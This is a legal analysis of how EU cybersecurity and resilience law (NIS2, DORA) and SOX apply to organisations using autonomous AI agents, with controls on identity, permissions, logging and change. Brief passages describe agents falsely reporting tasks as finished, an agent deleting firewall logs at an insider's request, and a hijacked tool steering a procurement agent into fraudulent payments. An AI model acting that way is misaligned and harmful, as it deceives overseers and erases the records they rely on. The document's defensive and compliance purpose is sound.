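# How far existing cybersecurity and resilience law already covers autonomous AI agents

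## AI agents and the laws on security, resilience and financial control

Cybersecurity and resilience laws require organisations to protect their computer systems, report serious failures and keep important services running when something breaks. Laws on financial control require companies to keep reliable accounts. Many businesses now use AI agents, which are software that receives a goal, works out the steps and acts on other systems to achieve it. These laws still apply to organisations that use agents, although they were not written with agents in mind.

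### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside itself, without human approval of every step. This working definition condenses five traits listed in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026): an agent splits a goal into smaller tasks, calls external tools, completes intermediate steps without asking each time, changes the state of other systems, and adjusts its plan based on the results. EU law does not define "AI agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission observes that people use the term inconsistently and for different kinds of artefacts, and it describes its own thinking on agents as preliminary.

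In an ordinary case, the finance manager of a wholesale company gives an agent the goal of paying every supplier invoice that is in order this week. The agent opens the accounts mailbox, extracts the amount and bank details from each PDF, and looks up the matching purchase order, the record of what the company agreed to buy. One invoice is for €4,200, but its order is for €4,000. The agent searches past correspondence, finds a message in which the buyer accepted a delivery surcharge, attaches it to the record and carries on. It then updates the ledger, sends the largest invoices to a manager for approval and instructs the bank to pay the rest.

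A conventional payment program would have stopped at the €200 difference unless a programmer had foreseen it. A chatbot could have explained the difference but would have left an employee to act. The agent could act itself because it had access to the mailbox, the ledger and the bank's payment interface. Nannini and colleagues regard the ability to call such tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

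Autonomy is a matter of degree. Some products require a person to confirm every action, and others complete the whole task without confirmation. The wholesaler's agent is between these two, because a manager still approves the largest payments.

An agent contains a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The model cannot carry out these requests itself, for example by opening a mailbox, so other software has to do it. That software, together with the instructions, the stored information and the access rights, turns the model into an agent. For this reason, the European Commission treats an agent as typically a general-purpose model plus an interface, which together make up an AI system.

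Different companies may be responsible for these parts. A provider develops a model or an agent and supplies it under its own name; a deployer uses the agent in its own work. In the invoice case, the company that developed the model and the software firm that built the agent on it could both be providers, while the wholesaler is the deployer. A company can also be both, such as a bank that builds its own agent on another company's model. When a payment goes to the wrong account, the fault may lie in the model, the software around it or the access rights the wholesaler granted, and no one company controls all three.

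The agent itself owes no legal duty. The EU's general cybersecurity law, for example, places duties on "entities", which it defines as natural or legal persons, and software is neither.

### Four families of law

That general law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* of 14 December 2022, known as NIS2, which replaced a 2016 directive that member states had implemented in very different ways. It sets cybersecurity duties for medium and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in sectors such as energy, transport and health; the European Commission's *NIS2 Directive* page lists 18 sectors. These organisations must manage the risks to the systems they use and limit the effect of incidents on the recipients of their services, so the law protects the public as well as the organisations. Its "all-hazards" approach covers system failure and human error as well as malicious attack,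 which matters because an AI agent can do serious damage without an attacker.

The EU regulates the digital resilience of financial firms through *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which it adopted on the same day as NIS2. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, a date that Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a financial regulation blog, takes from the Official Journal. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies. The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, says they must be able to "withstand, respond to and recover from" disruption of their information and communication technology (ICT). Earlier financial rules often dealt with technology risk by making firms hold capital against it, whereas DORA requires firms to be able to protect against, detect, contain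 and recover from disruption, and to repair the damage. Besides protecting individual firms and their customers, DORA aims to protect the whole financial system, because its drafters feared that a local failure at any one of roughly 22,000 financial entities could spread. Where a bank would fall under both laws, DORA's rules on risk management and incident reporting replace those in NIS2.

The US law in this group, the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (SOX), is twenty years older. It became law on 30 July 2002, and its stated purpose is to protect investors by improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures. It requires listed companies to maintain, assess and certify their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the published accounts are reliable. SOX is not a cybersecurity law, but it is relevant to the invoice agent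 because the agent makes entries in the company's ledger. Even if no outsider has tampered with the agent, it can record an expense in the wrong year, which in a listed company is a question of financial control.

The last family of rules covers continuity of service. These rules are spread across several laws with different dates. Some are in the laws above. DORA requires financial firms to keep a continuity policy for their technology and to test their continuity plans at least once a year, and NIS2 includes backups, disaster recovery and crisis management among its minimum measures. Others apply to particular sectors, such as electricity and health care. They protect the people who rely on a service, such as customers making payments, households that need power, and patients. The main issue with agents is that organisations may come to depend on them. A hospital that lets an agent schedule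 its operating theatres needs another way to schedule them when the agent, or the model behind it, is unavailable.

### How older laws can cover a new technology

All four families are technology-neutral, meaning they regulate an organisation's systems and results whatever technology it uses. Under NIS2, a "network and information system" includes any device, or group of connected devices, that automatically processes digital data under the control of a program, along with the data itself. That definition covers the machines on which an agent runs as well as a payroll server from 1995. DORA uses the same definition and adds the "ICT asset", which is any software or hardware asset in the systems that a financial firm uses. The recitals of NIS2, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, do mention AI, but as a technology that organisations should consider adopting to improve their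 own security.

Neutral drafting helps a law stay current as technology changes. Nannini and colleagues explain that the drafters of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, chose a functional definition so that they would not have to revise it whenever AI systems took a new form. The same reasoning applies to cybersecurity law, since a statute that listed the technologies of 2022 would already have gaps.

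The drawback of a general duty is that it doesn't specify which measures would satisfy it. NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and what is appropriate depends on the state of the art, relevant standards, cost, the size of the organisation, its exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. Decades of practice have established what this means for a customer database, but there is much less practice to draw on for software that can decide on its own that a €200 discrepancy is acceptable.

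If an organisation falls under NIS2, its duty to manage risk covers the systems it uses for its operations, including any agent that runs on them. The uncertainty is about what the organisation must do to meet that duty. Commentators sometimes treat the coverage itself as uncertain. Steptoe, a law firm, writes that organisations under NIS2 "may need" to include their agents in their overall approach to cybersecurity risk, which is too cautious given the text of the directive.

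### The ranks of legal text

How firmly a rule binds a deployer depends on the kind of legal text that contains it. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. DORA is a regulation, so banks in Lisbon and Helsinki must follow the same articles, which begin "Financial entities shall".

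NIS2 is a directive, so it requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how. Its central duties begin "Member States shall ensure", and companies take their actual obligations from the national laws that implement it. Until a company's country passes such a law, the directive binds only the government. States had until 17 October 2024 to pass these laws, but ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, reports that only Belgium, Croatia, Hungary, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania met the deadline. Countries may also demand more than NIS2 requires. A group that runs one agent in five countries may therefore have to check five national laws.

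The European Commission adopts detailed, legally binding technical rules under powers granted by the main laws. For DORA, these include a series of "regulatory technical standards", such as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 on ICT risk management. For NIS2, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets technical requirements for cloud services, data centres and certain other digital businesses. Unlike DORA's technical standards, the international security standards to which NIS2 refers, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 series, are not themselves law, although a supervisor may well look to them when judging what is appropriate.

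Supervisory guidance has the lowest rank. It states how a regulator reads a law or expects firms to apply it, and it creates no binding duty. For example, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), published by Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, discusses how DORA's requirements apply to AI. BaFin describes the document as non-mandatory help that is neither a binding interpretation of DORA nor intended to set supervisory expectations. A German bank that departs from the guidance does not break the law merely by doing so, but it would be unwise to ignore the guidance because BaFin also inspects the bank.

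Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties of their own. This EU ranking does not apply to SOX, a US federal statute that binds companies directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, adds binding rules under it.

### The question for each duty

In its guidance, BaFin classes AI systems as a subset of the network and information systems that DORA already covers, and it treats the model itself as a software asset. A bank that runs the invoice agent can therefore conclude that the agent belongs in its ordinary management of technology risk. But BaFin expressly sets aside autonomy and adaptiveness, which are part of the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The difficulty with agents lies in these properties, which distinguish them from the bank's other software. BaFin doesn't tell the bank how much the agent may decide alone.

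A law may bind a deployer in general terms without establishing what compliance means when software makes the decisions. Each of the four families of law needs to be tested for this problem, with three possible findings for any given duty.

A duty clearly applies if its words cover the agent, or the deployer's use of it, on any reasonable reading. For example, DORA requires financial firms to identify and document their ICT assets. The bank's agent is software in the bank's systems, so it belongs in the inventory of these assets.

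Other duties apply only under one interpretation of the law, and no binding text or court has settled whether that interpretation is correct. DORA also requires policies that limit access to what is necessary for "legitimate and approved functions and activities only". Suppose the bank has approved paying suppliers. If that approval covers whatever steps payment requires, the agent was entitled to search old correspondence about a surcharge. If the bank must approve each kind of step, the search may have exceeded what was approved. Guidance can make one reading more persuasive but not binding.

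Finally, a duty does not apply if the law does not cover the organisation, the system or the event. A furniture maker that runs the same invoice agent has no duties under DORA, because it is not a financial firm. If its shares trade on a US exchange, it is still responsible for its accounts under SOX.

Each finding applies to a single duty, so one statute can produce every kind of finding. Even a clear finding establishes only that the deployer owes the duty. For example, a hospital covered by NIS2 must take appropriate measures to manage the risks of its scheduling agent, but the directive does not specify how many of the agent's decisions a person must review.

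## When an agent and the organisation using it fall within the rules

A hospital, a bank and a clothing wholesaler can run the same agent and have quite different legal duties, because whether NIS2 or DORA applies depends first on the organisation. Whether these laws regulate the agent matters only once the organisation is in scope.

### Organisations under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive is aimed at organisations that operate in the EU, are at least medium-sized, and belong to a type listed in one of its two annexes. Annex I covers energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II adds postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, certain kinds of manufacturing, online platforms and research.

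The entries are often narrower than these labels suggest. The food entry covers only wholesale distribution and industrial production, so the wholesaler with the invoice agent falls under NIS2 if it deals in food but not if it deals in clothes. A sideline can also bring a company into scope. Waste management counts only if it is the company's principal activity, but the entry for operators of electric-car charging points has no such limit, so a large hotel chain that runs its own chargers may be covered even though the annexes don't list hotels.

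NIS2 takes its size thresholds from a 2003 Commission recommendation, under which a company is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and its turnover or balance sheet is no more than €10 million. NIS2 excludes most small organisations, but not those whose failure would do unusual harm. It covers telecoms operators, central government bodies and a country's only provider of a service essential to society or the economy, whatever their size. Member states may also add local authorities and educational institutions.

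NIS2 classes the organisations it covers as "essential" or "important". Large organisations in the Annex I sectors are essential, as are some others, such as central government bodies. The rest are important. A hospital with 900 staff is essential, and one with 120 is normally important. A food wholesaler is normally important whatever its size, because food is in Annex II. The class affects how closely the authorities supervise an organisation and how much they can fine it. Both classes must manage the risks of the systems they use, so the smaller hospital must also manage the risks of its scheduling agent.

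Many deployers fall outside NIS2. Law firms, construction companies, clothing retailers and newspapers have no duties under it at any size, unless they also do work that it covers. The directive also excludes public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement, and its definition of public administration leaves out courts, parliaments and central banks. A court could let an agent manage its case files without having any NIS2 duties, although other laws, such as data protection law, would still apply.

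### Financial firms under DORA

DORA covers twenty categories of "financial entity", including banks, insurers, investment firms, payment institutions, credit rating agencies and crowdfunding platforms. It has no general size threshold, so a payment institution with eight employees is in scope. However, firms apply DORA's risk-management rules in proportion to their size, risk profile and complexity.

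DORA excludes small and medium-sized insurance intermediaries (including brokers), pension institutions whose schemes have no more than 15 members in total, and the smallest insurers and fund managers. It also excludes companies that operate payment systems, which is more surprising because its recitals acknowledge that attacks on these systems can cause severe business disruption and affect key economic functions such as payments. The recitals leave the question of including these operators to a later review.

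DORA takes priority over NIS2 because NIS2 gives way to EU sector rules that are at least equivalent to its own. The two laws overlap little, since NIS2 lists only three of DORA's twenty categories of financial entity: banks, trading venues and central counterparties (which stand between the two sides of a trade). Insurers are in neither NIS2 annex, so the question of priority doesn't arise for them.

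This priority applies only to the financial firm itself. If a bank's IT subsidiary runs the invoice agent for the whole group, the bank is responsible for the agent under DORA. The subsidiary can also have its own duties under NIS2 if it is large enough and provides managed IT services.

A few institutions fall outside both laws. Member states may exempt certain development banks, credit unions and similar bodies from DORA, and NIS2 then excludes the same bodies, so it cannot serve as a fallback.

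The table applies both laws to some typical deployers, assuming that their country has implemented NIS2.

| Deployer | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 900 staff | Essential | Outside |
| Hospital, 120 staff | Normally important | Outside |
| Food wholesaler, 300 staff | Normally important | Outside |
| Clothing wholesaler, 300 staff | Outside | Outside |
| Bank | Listed, but DORA's rules take priority | Covered |
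| Insurer | Not listed | Covered |
| Payment institution, 8 staff | Not listed | Covered |
| Insurance broker, 40 staff | Not listed | Outside |

### Where NIS2 is in force

The assumption about national law still fails in some large countries, which have not fully implemented the directive. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 governments, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026). In the summer of 2026 it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the Commission asked the court to impose a lump sum on each country, plus daily penalties until it implements the directive in full.

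The Dutch upper house has since approved a law covering about 8,000 organisations, which was due to take effect on 15 August 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*. Ireland still had no such law on 24 August, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). Spain's government approved a draft bill in January 2025, but Spain had not enacted it as of June 2026.

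France's National Assembly adopted the bill on 17 November 2026, and deputies and senators must now agree on a common version, according to *Cybersécurité* (2026) from LCP, the French parliament's television channel. RTL's *15.000 entreprises concernées, débats sur le chiffrement* (2026) reports that the bill would cover more than 18,000 organisations. Musset (2026), in *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*, describes a gradual process for compliance, with a target of the end of 2028.

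For a deployer, a delay in implementing NIS2 can matter more than the details of its definitions. Until the French bill becomes law, a hospital in Lyon has no NIS2 duties for its scheduling agent, though older national rules may bind it. A hospital of the same size in Munich already has these duties because Germany has implemented the directive. The delay doesn't exempt a bank in Lyon, because DORA applies directly.

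On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments that would narrow the scope of NIS2 and limit how far countries can go beyond the directive. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports an estimate that 29,000 companies would leave its scope or face lighter supervision. The firm expects agreement on the amendments to depend on a wider package of cybersecurity laws, and warns companies of changing requirements until at least 2027. In July 2026 CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, still described the amendments as proposals. A company near the edge of scope should therefore work from the existing directive, as implemented in its own country.

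### Why an agent counts as a regulated system

NIS2's definition of a "network and information system" covers electronic communications networks, programmed devices, and the data that these networks or devices store, process, retrieve or transmit for their own operation, use, protection and maintenance.

An agent easily fits this definition. The servers it runs on are devices, and the software that calls its tools is a program that makes those devices process data. The model's weights (the numbers set during training), the agent's instructions and its memory of earlier tasks are all stored data that the system needs to run. The definition applies whether or not a programmer foresaw each step.

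DORA defines an ICT asset as software or hardware in the systems that a financial firm uses, whether or not the firm owns them. This matters because most deployers run their agents on a model in someone else's data centre. A hosted model can also be an "ICT service" under DORA, in which case the rules on suppliers apply.

BaFin reached the same result in its guidance of 18 December 2025, starting instead from the AI Act's definition of an AI system as a "machine-based system". Commission guidelines explain that "machine-based" refers to the hardware and software that make the system work. BaFin concluded from this that an AI system is a combination of ICT assets and infrastructure, with the model as one of the assets, and so falls under DORA.

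BaFin's reasoning is sound, but it uses only the least distinctive part of the AI Act's definition, "machine-based", which also describes a spreadsheet. BaFin left out autonomy and adaptiveness, as well as the model's mathematical method, data and validation. The guidance therefore establishes only that an agent is at least ordinary software under DORA.

BaFin's examples have the same limit. Its long case study concerns an assistant that drafts texts, emails and presentations for staff to use. The guidance comes closer to agents when it mentions insurers that use AI to help settle claims, for instance by paying small ones automatically. It also calls for more extensive controls on AI in critical or important functions than on assistants that work entirely under human supervision and take no part in decisions. By that logic, an agent that pays claims on its own would need the more extensive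 controls.

BaFin's guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* predicts that supervisors will treat it as a benchmark. The guidance's status hardly matters for the basic classification, because DORA's own definitions already cover an agent.

### Whether an agent's mistakes are a regulated risk

Even when an agent is a regulated system, its mistakes may not all be regulated risks. BaFin treats hallucinations, which are convincing but false statements by a model, as not directly relevant to ICT risk. This makes sense for an assistant whose drafts a person checks, but less so for the invoice agent, which could invent a digit in a bank account number and send the money.

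DORA defines ICT risk more widely than BaFin's remark implies. The definition covers any reasonably identifiable circumstance in the use of a firm's systems that may compromise the security of those systems, of "operations and processes", or of the provision of services. If security means only resistance to things like intrusion, data loss and breakdown, a misdirected payment by a working agent is a business error, but on a wider reading, a payment process that sends money to invented accounts is not secure.

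The wider reading is only an interpretation, but it is the better one, because the definition lists operations and processes separately from the systems, and listing them would add little if only damage to the systems counted. The wider reading is harder to support under NIS2, which defines risk in terms of an "incident", an event that compromises data or services in specified ways.

### The European authorities' statement of July 2026

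On 31 July 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets in the EU, jointly addressed the newest AI models. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) calls existing law, "especially" DORA and the AI Act, a "solid foundation" for dealing with the risks that follow the release of highly capable models. This is not official confirmation that the law already covers agents.

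The phrase doesn't support that reading. The authorities were mainly concerned with outsiders who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster than banks can repair them. The statement's annex gives sixteen examples of protective measures, all against attacks. For instance, firms should protect their source code because AI can search leaked code for flaws, and they should scan continuously because an attacker may exploit a new flaw at once.

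The annex even suggests giving AI more work inside the firm, such as managing vulnerabilities in real time. It comes closest to addressing failures of a firm's own automation in the entry on automatic software patches. That entry advises firms to consider the risks that automation introduces and to keep fallback plans and a way to reverse changes.

Two passages in the main text are more relevant to agents. One says that prevention relies on complete and continuously updated inventories of IT assets, including "AI/ML components". The other says that firms should review their risk limits to reflect their internal use of frontier models and their indirect exposure to them. Together they support the view that a bank's own agent belongs in its inventory and its risk management. Neither mentions autonomy or an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker being involved.

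The statement also creates no new duties. The authorities "encourage" firms to adjust their processes and note that the annex adds no requirements. A bank that wants to know whether DORA covers its agent should rely on DORA's definitions, which are binding and clearer on this point.

### Agents that staff install without approval

Much of this assumes that the organisation knows it has an agent, but an employee can connect one to a work mailbox in an afternoon without telling anyone. The definitions of a network and information system and of an ICT asset do not require management's approval. If an accounts clerk at a bank installs an agent on a work laptop and uses it to process invoices, the natural reading is that the bank is using it, because otherwise a firm could reduce its duties by failing to notice what its staff were doing.

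BaFin takes a similar view of software that staff build for themselves. It observes that AI coding assistants now let business departments create complex applications without the IT department. DORA does not distinguish between these applications and those built by the IT department, so BaFin applies the same requirements for skills, testing and development to both. The guidance does not specifically discuss unapproved agents, but its reasoning also covers an agent that a trading desk builds for itself.

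A firm can also acquire AI without anyone choosing to install it, for example through a software update. BaFin warns that a program planned without AI can become an AI system if it calls an external model, and that standard office software may call an AI assistant without the user knowing. To keep its inventory complete, a firm therefore cannot rely on asking staff what they have installed, and has to look for AI functions in its software and for connections to outside models.

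The hardest case is when a bank employee forwards customers' invoices to an agent on a private phone, under a personal account. The bank owns neither the device nor the account and has no contract with the provider, so one can argue that it is not using the agent. But the work mailbox and the customer data are part of the bank's systems however the rules are read, and the bank must protect them even if the agent never belongs in its inventory.

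## Security controls: identity, access, logging, changes and testing

Once an organisation knows it has an agent, it has to secure it, and the law describes how in more detail for some organisations than for others. Article 21 of the European Union's NIS2 directive lists ten minimum measures for every organisation it covers, most of them in a single line. Its only text on access rights is the phrase "access control policies". A hospital with a scheduling agent must look to its national law for anything more detailed.

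*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) expands the ten measures into a detailed annex, but only for cloud, data-centre and managed-service providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few similar businesses. A bank's IT subsidiary that runs the invoice agent as a managed service must therefore follow the annex. The hospital does not have to, but the annex is still a good indication of what Article 21 means for it, because the annex is based on the kind of international standards NIS2 refers to. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published technical guidance on applying the annex.

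Financial firms follow Articles 8 to 12 of the European Union's DORA. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, DORA's technical standard on ICT risk, contains the details. A few kinds of small firm, including some investment firms and pension institutions, follow only the shorter list of duties in Article 16.

### Inventory

DORA requires financial firms to keep an inventory of their ICT assets that shows how the assets depend on each other, and to update it whenever there is a major change. Firms must also document every process that depends on an outside technology supplier. The entry for an invoice agent must therefore cover the model, the company that hosts it, and the links to the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system. If the ledger is an old system, all but the smallest firms must assess the risk before and after connecting the agent to it.

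The European Commission's annex also requires a complete and up-to-date inventory but lets each organisation choose a suitable level of detail. For an agent, a list of software is not very informative. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, the data that flows through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A deployer could use the same list.

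These duties clearly cover an agent, but they are awkward to apply to agents that create other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, notes that some agents can start "sub-agents" for parts of a task. A sub-agent might exist for two minutes, so an inventory that an employee updates monthly would miss it. A reasonable solution is to list the main agent, the kinds of sub-agent it may start and the access those sub-agents receive. The annex's wording is flexible enough to permit this, though it doesn't mention the problem.

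### Identity

Both detailed texts distinguish people from systems, and an agent is a system. DORA's technical standard requires firms to uniquely identify and authenticate all "natural persons and systems" that access their information. It also requires a unique account for each member of staff, including suppliers' staff. An agent is not staff, so only the first requirement covers it. A bank must therefore be able to tell its invoice agent apart from every other system and person.

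The NIS2 annex requires unique identities for both systems and users, and it links each user's identity to "a single person". One of its recitals defines users as the natural and legal persons who have access to the organisation's systems, so an agent is not a user. For the identities of systems, the annex requires only "oversight", so the organisation doesn't have to link an agent's identity to anyone. The recitals suggest that the inventory should name an owner for each asset, which would fill this gap, but recitals aren't binding.

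The distinction does not hold in the annex's rule on access policies. These policies must address access by systems, but they must also ensure that the organisation grants access only to authenticated "users". If only persons were users, software could never have access. The Commission can't have meant that, since another recital expressly mentions access by applications. The sensible reading is that an agent must authenticate too.

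The annex requires multi-factor authentication for users where appropriate, but an agent cannot confirm a login on a phone as a person can. DORA's technical standard avoids this problem by requiring "strong authentication methods" for privileged access and for systems that support critical or important functions, whether a person or a program is logging in. For an agent, that could mean a short-lived cryptographic key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly.

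### Borrowed credentials and chains of agents

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use an employee's login. But if an accounts clerk at a bank gives the invoice agent her login, the ledger shows her name beside every entry the agent makes.

DORA's technical standard requires firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to keep users identifiable for their actions "at all times". If an agent uses a bank clerk's login, the bank could argue that the clerk is identifiable and is responsible for her tools, just as she is for a spreadsheet macro. That argument is reasonable when she starts each task and checks the result, but weak when the agent pays an invoice because of an email she hasn't read. The bank also has a separate duty to identify systems, and an agent that uses the clerk's login has no identity of its own. The better reading is that the bank must give it one,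 although the standard does not define when a person's tool counts as a separate system.

The NIS2 annex also restricts shared identities, but only those "assigned to multiple persons". One clerk and one agent are not multiple persons, so a login they share doesn't need the special approval the annex requires. The organisation must still give its systems unique identities. The hospital is subject only to Article 21 and national law, so whether a person and an agent may share a login there depends on what counts as an appropriate access policy.

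Agents that pass work to each other raise a harder problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its extensive rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

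Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent's actions should never exceed the access rights of the user who made the request. Enforcing this along a chain of agents requires giving each agent the identity of the user who started the task. Neither EU text requires that. If a purchasing agent asks a payment agent to pay a supplier, the log can correctly name both agents but omit the employee who made the original request. A careful firm would record that request at each step. A bank might argue that it has met the rule on identifiable users without doing so, because no user made the payment, but the rule would then lose its effect whenever a firm automated a task.

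The rule on separation of duties is more useful. DORA's technical standard requires firms to prevent combinations of access rights that someone could use to circumvent controls. If one agent can add suppliers, and a second can pay them and carries out any request from the first, the first agent effectively has both rights. A bank that checks each agent's permissions separately would miss this combination.

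### Permissions

Both detailed texts require least privilege, the main rule on permissions, which limits access to what the task needs. This rule works for software as well as for people. Financial firms must also update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

It is hard to know in advance what access an agent's task needs, because the agent chooses its steps as it works. The invoice agent may need old correspondence for one invoice in fifty, so permanent access to the whole archive is too much for the other forty-nine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give simpler examples of excessive access, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also warn against systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on that decision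 after circumstances have changed. A six-monthly review would satisfy DORA's standard but would not catch this.

Nannini and colleagues argue that organisations must enforce an agent's limits outside the model. They don't count an instruction such as "do not delete files" as a security control, because the model may ignore it after an attack or through its own unexpected behaviour. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can only read the inbox, with no function for sending or deleting. They also recommend issuing credentials only for the next action, authorising each use of a tool separately, and reducing the agent's rights when it handles input from a source the organisation doesn't trust.

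They derive this from the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that would not normally include the invoice agent. For a bank, however, DORA supports much the same conclusion, because its technical standard requires "controls and tools to prevent unauthorised access", and an instruction that a model can disregard does not prevent such access. Under Article 21 of NIS2, the same conclusion depends on what counts as an appropriate measure.

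Enforcement outside the model helps prevent an agent from doing harm with permissions it properly holds only if those permissions are narrow. A payment interface that lets an agent pay suppliers also lets it pay a fraudster posing as one, unless, for instance, the agent can pay only into accounts that a person has already approved. Nannini and colleagues understate this limit when they present external enforcement as the way to close the gap left by current defences, including this kind of harm.

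### Logging

DORA's technical standard requires firms to log access, changes, network traffic and the activity of their ICT systems. The NIS2 annex has a longer list of what organisations must log where appropriate, including all privileged access and any pause in logging. The invoice agent's payments and ledger entries will therefore leave a record.

Neither list includes what an investigator would need to understand the agent's choices: the documents it read, its instructions, its memory and the model version. Without these, the log records that the agent paid €4,200 at 14:02 but not that it relied on a message about a delivery surcharge. DORA's standard requires enough detail to detect anomalies effectively, which is a good argument for logging what the agent reads but does not clearly require it. Keeping a complete copy of every email the agent opens would also give the firm a sensitive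 archive to protect.

An agent's own account of its work can't replace a log. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted them. Nannini and colleagues also want logs to distinguish actions the user initiated from those the AI initiated, which is impossible if both use the same login.

Firms must protect logs from tampering and deletion, including by their own agents. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Under either EU text, the company's mistake was giving the agent write access to the logs.

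### Anomaly detection

DORA requires firms to detect anomalous activity promptly, with alert thresholds and automatic warnings to the staff who respond to incidents. Some of its wording suits people better than agents. Its instruction to the European financial authorities to draft detailed monitoring rules includes working patterns such as "hours" among the indicators of odd behaviour. Logging in at three in the morning is suspicious for a clerk but may be normal for an agent. More useful signs would be a sudden rise in payments per hour, a run of new bank accounts, or a tool the agent has never used before. Firms can choose such thresholds themselves, so the duty fits an agent if the firm adapts its monitoring.

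Detection under DORA covers more than attacks. The technical standard lists the signs that firms must consider when deciding whether to start their incident response, including an adverse impact on the firm's "transactions and operations". An agent that paid the wrong suppliers through its own error would have such an impact. This supports the wider reading of ICT risk, under which a working agent's mistakes are a security matter.

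An attacker who controls a trusted agent is harder to spot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that detection tools learn what normal behaviour looks like and may not raise an alarm while an intruder acts under the agent's identity.

### Changes that nobody approved

DORA requires firms to record, test, assess and approve all changes to their ICT systems, and its technical standard requires those who approve a change to be independent of those who request or make it. The NIS2 annex has a similar rule for changes to software, hardware and configuration. Giving an agent a new tool or rewriting its instructions is clearly such a change.

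An agent's behaviour can also change when the supplier updates the model it hosts, perhaps under the same name. Such an update changes software the bank uses, and DORA's wording is not limited to changes the bank makes itself. But the bank can't approve an update it learns about afterwards, so it needs a contract that provides either a fixed version of the model or advance notice of updates. Otherwise it can only test the agent after the update, which falls short of what DORA requires.

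It is harder to decide when an update to an agent's memory counts as a change that needs approval. Suppose a buyer accepts three delivery surcharges in a row, and the agent stores a note that this supplier's surcharges are acceptable. The next month it pays a €900 surcharge that no one has accepted. Only the note is new; the software, instructions and permissions are the same. Requiring approval for every note would make it hard for the agent to have a memory at all, and banks don't approve each new row in a customer database either. But if notes never needed approval, the agent could gradually rewrite its own working rules without anyone checking. A workable approach is to approve in advance what the memory may contain and which decisions it may affect, and to treat anything beyond that as a change. The EU texts don't specify when a memory update counts as a change, so each firm has to decide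 and be ready to justify its decision.

An agent can behave differently even when its memory stays the same. It may accept a €200 difference on Monday and reject the same difference on Tuesday because it read different emails beforehand. Change control cannot deal with this, so the firm has to rely on testing and monitoring.

Nannini and colleagues examine the same problem under the AI Act, which requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. They regard adaptation that the provider foresaw and tested as normal operation. Learning that alters the model's weights after deployment may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. They consider gradual drift the hardest case, in which an agent accumulates memory or finds new ways to combine its tools. They recommend keeping dated versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies,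 comparing its behaviour with a baseline, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set threshold. DORA doesn't use the concept of substantial modification, but dated versions would give a bank a fixed record to approve and to compare with later versions.

Agents also make changes themselves, as when a coding agent writes, tests and installs a program. Under DORA's technical standard, the agent can't also approve its own work. A second agent might approve it, but a human is the safer choice, because two agents that use the same model may overlook the same fault, which makes it hard to call the approval independent.

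### Testing

DORA's technical standard requires financial firms to test a new system before putting it into use, to verify that it is "adequate to perform as intended". One test of each case can be enough for a conventional program, because it processes the same invoice the same way every time. An agent may handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next, so the firm has to run each case repeatedly. The standard doesn't set an acceptable number of failures, so the firm also has to decide how many it will tolerate.

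The standard also requires reviews of source code. A firm can review the code that connects the model to its tools, but the model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can read like a program. Under the rules on test data, test environments may normally hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised data, so a bank needs special, time-limited approval to test its agent on real correspondence.

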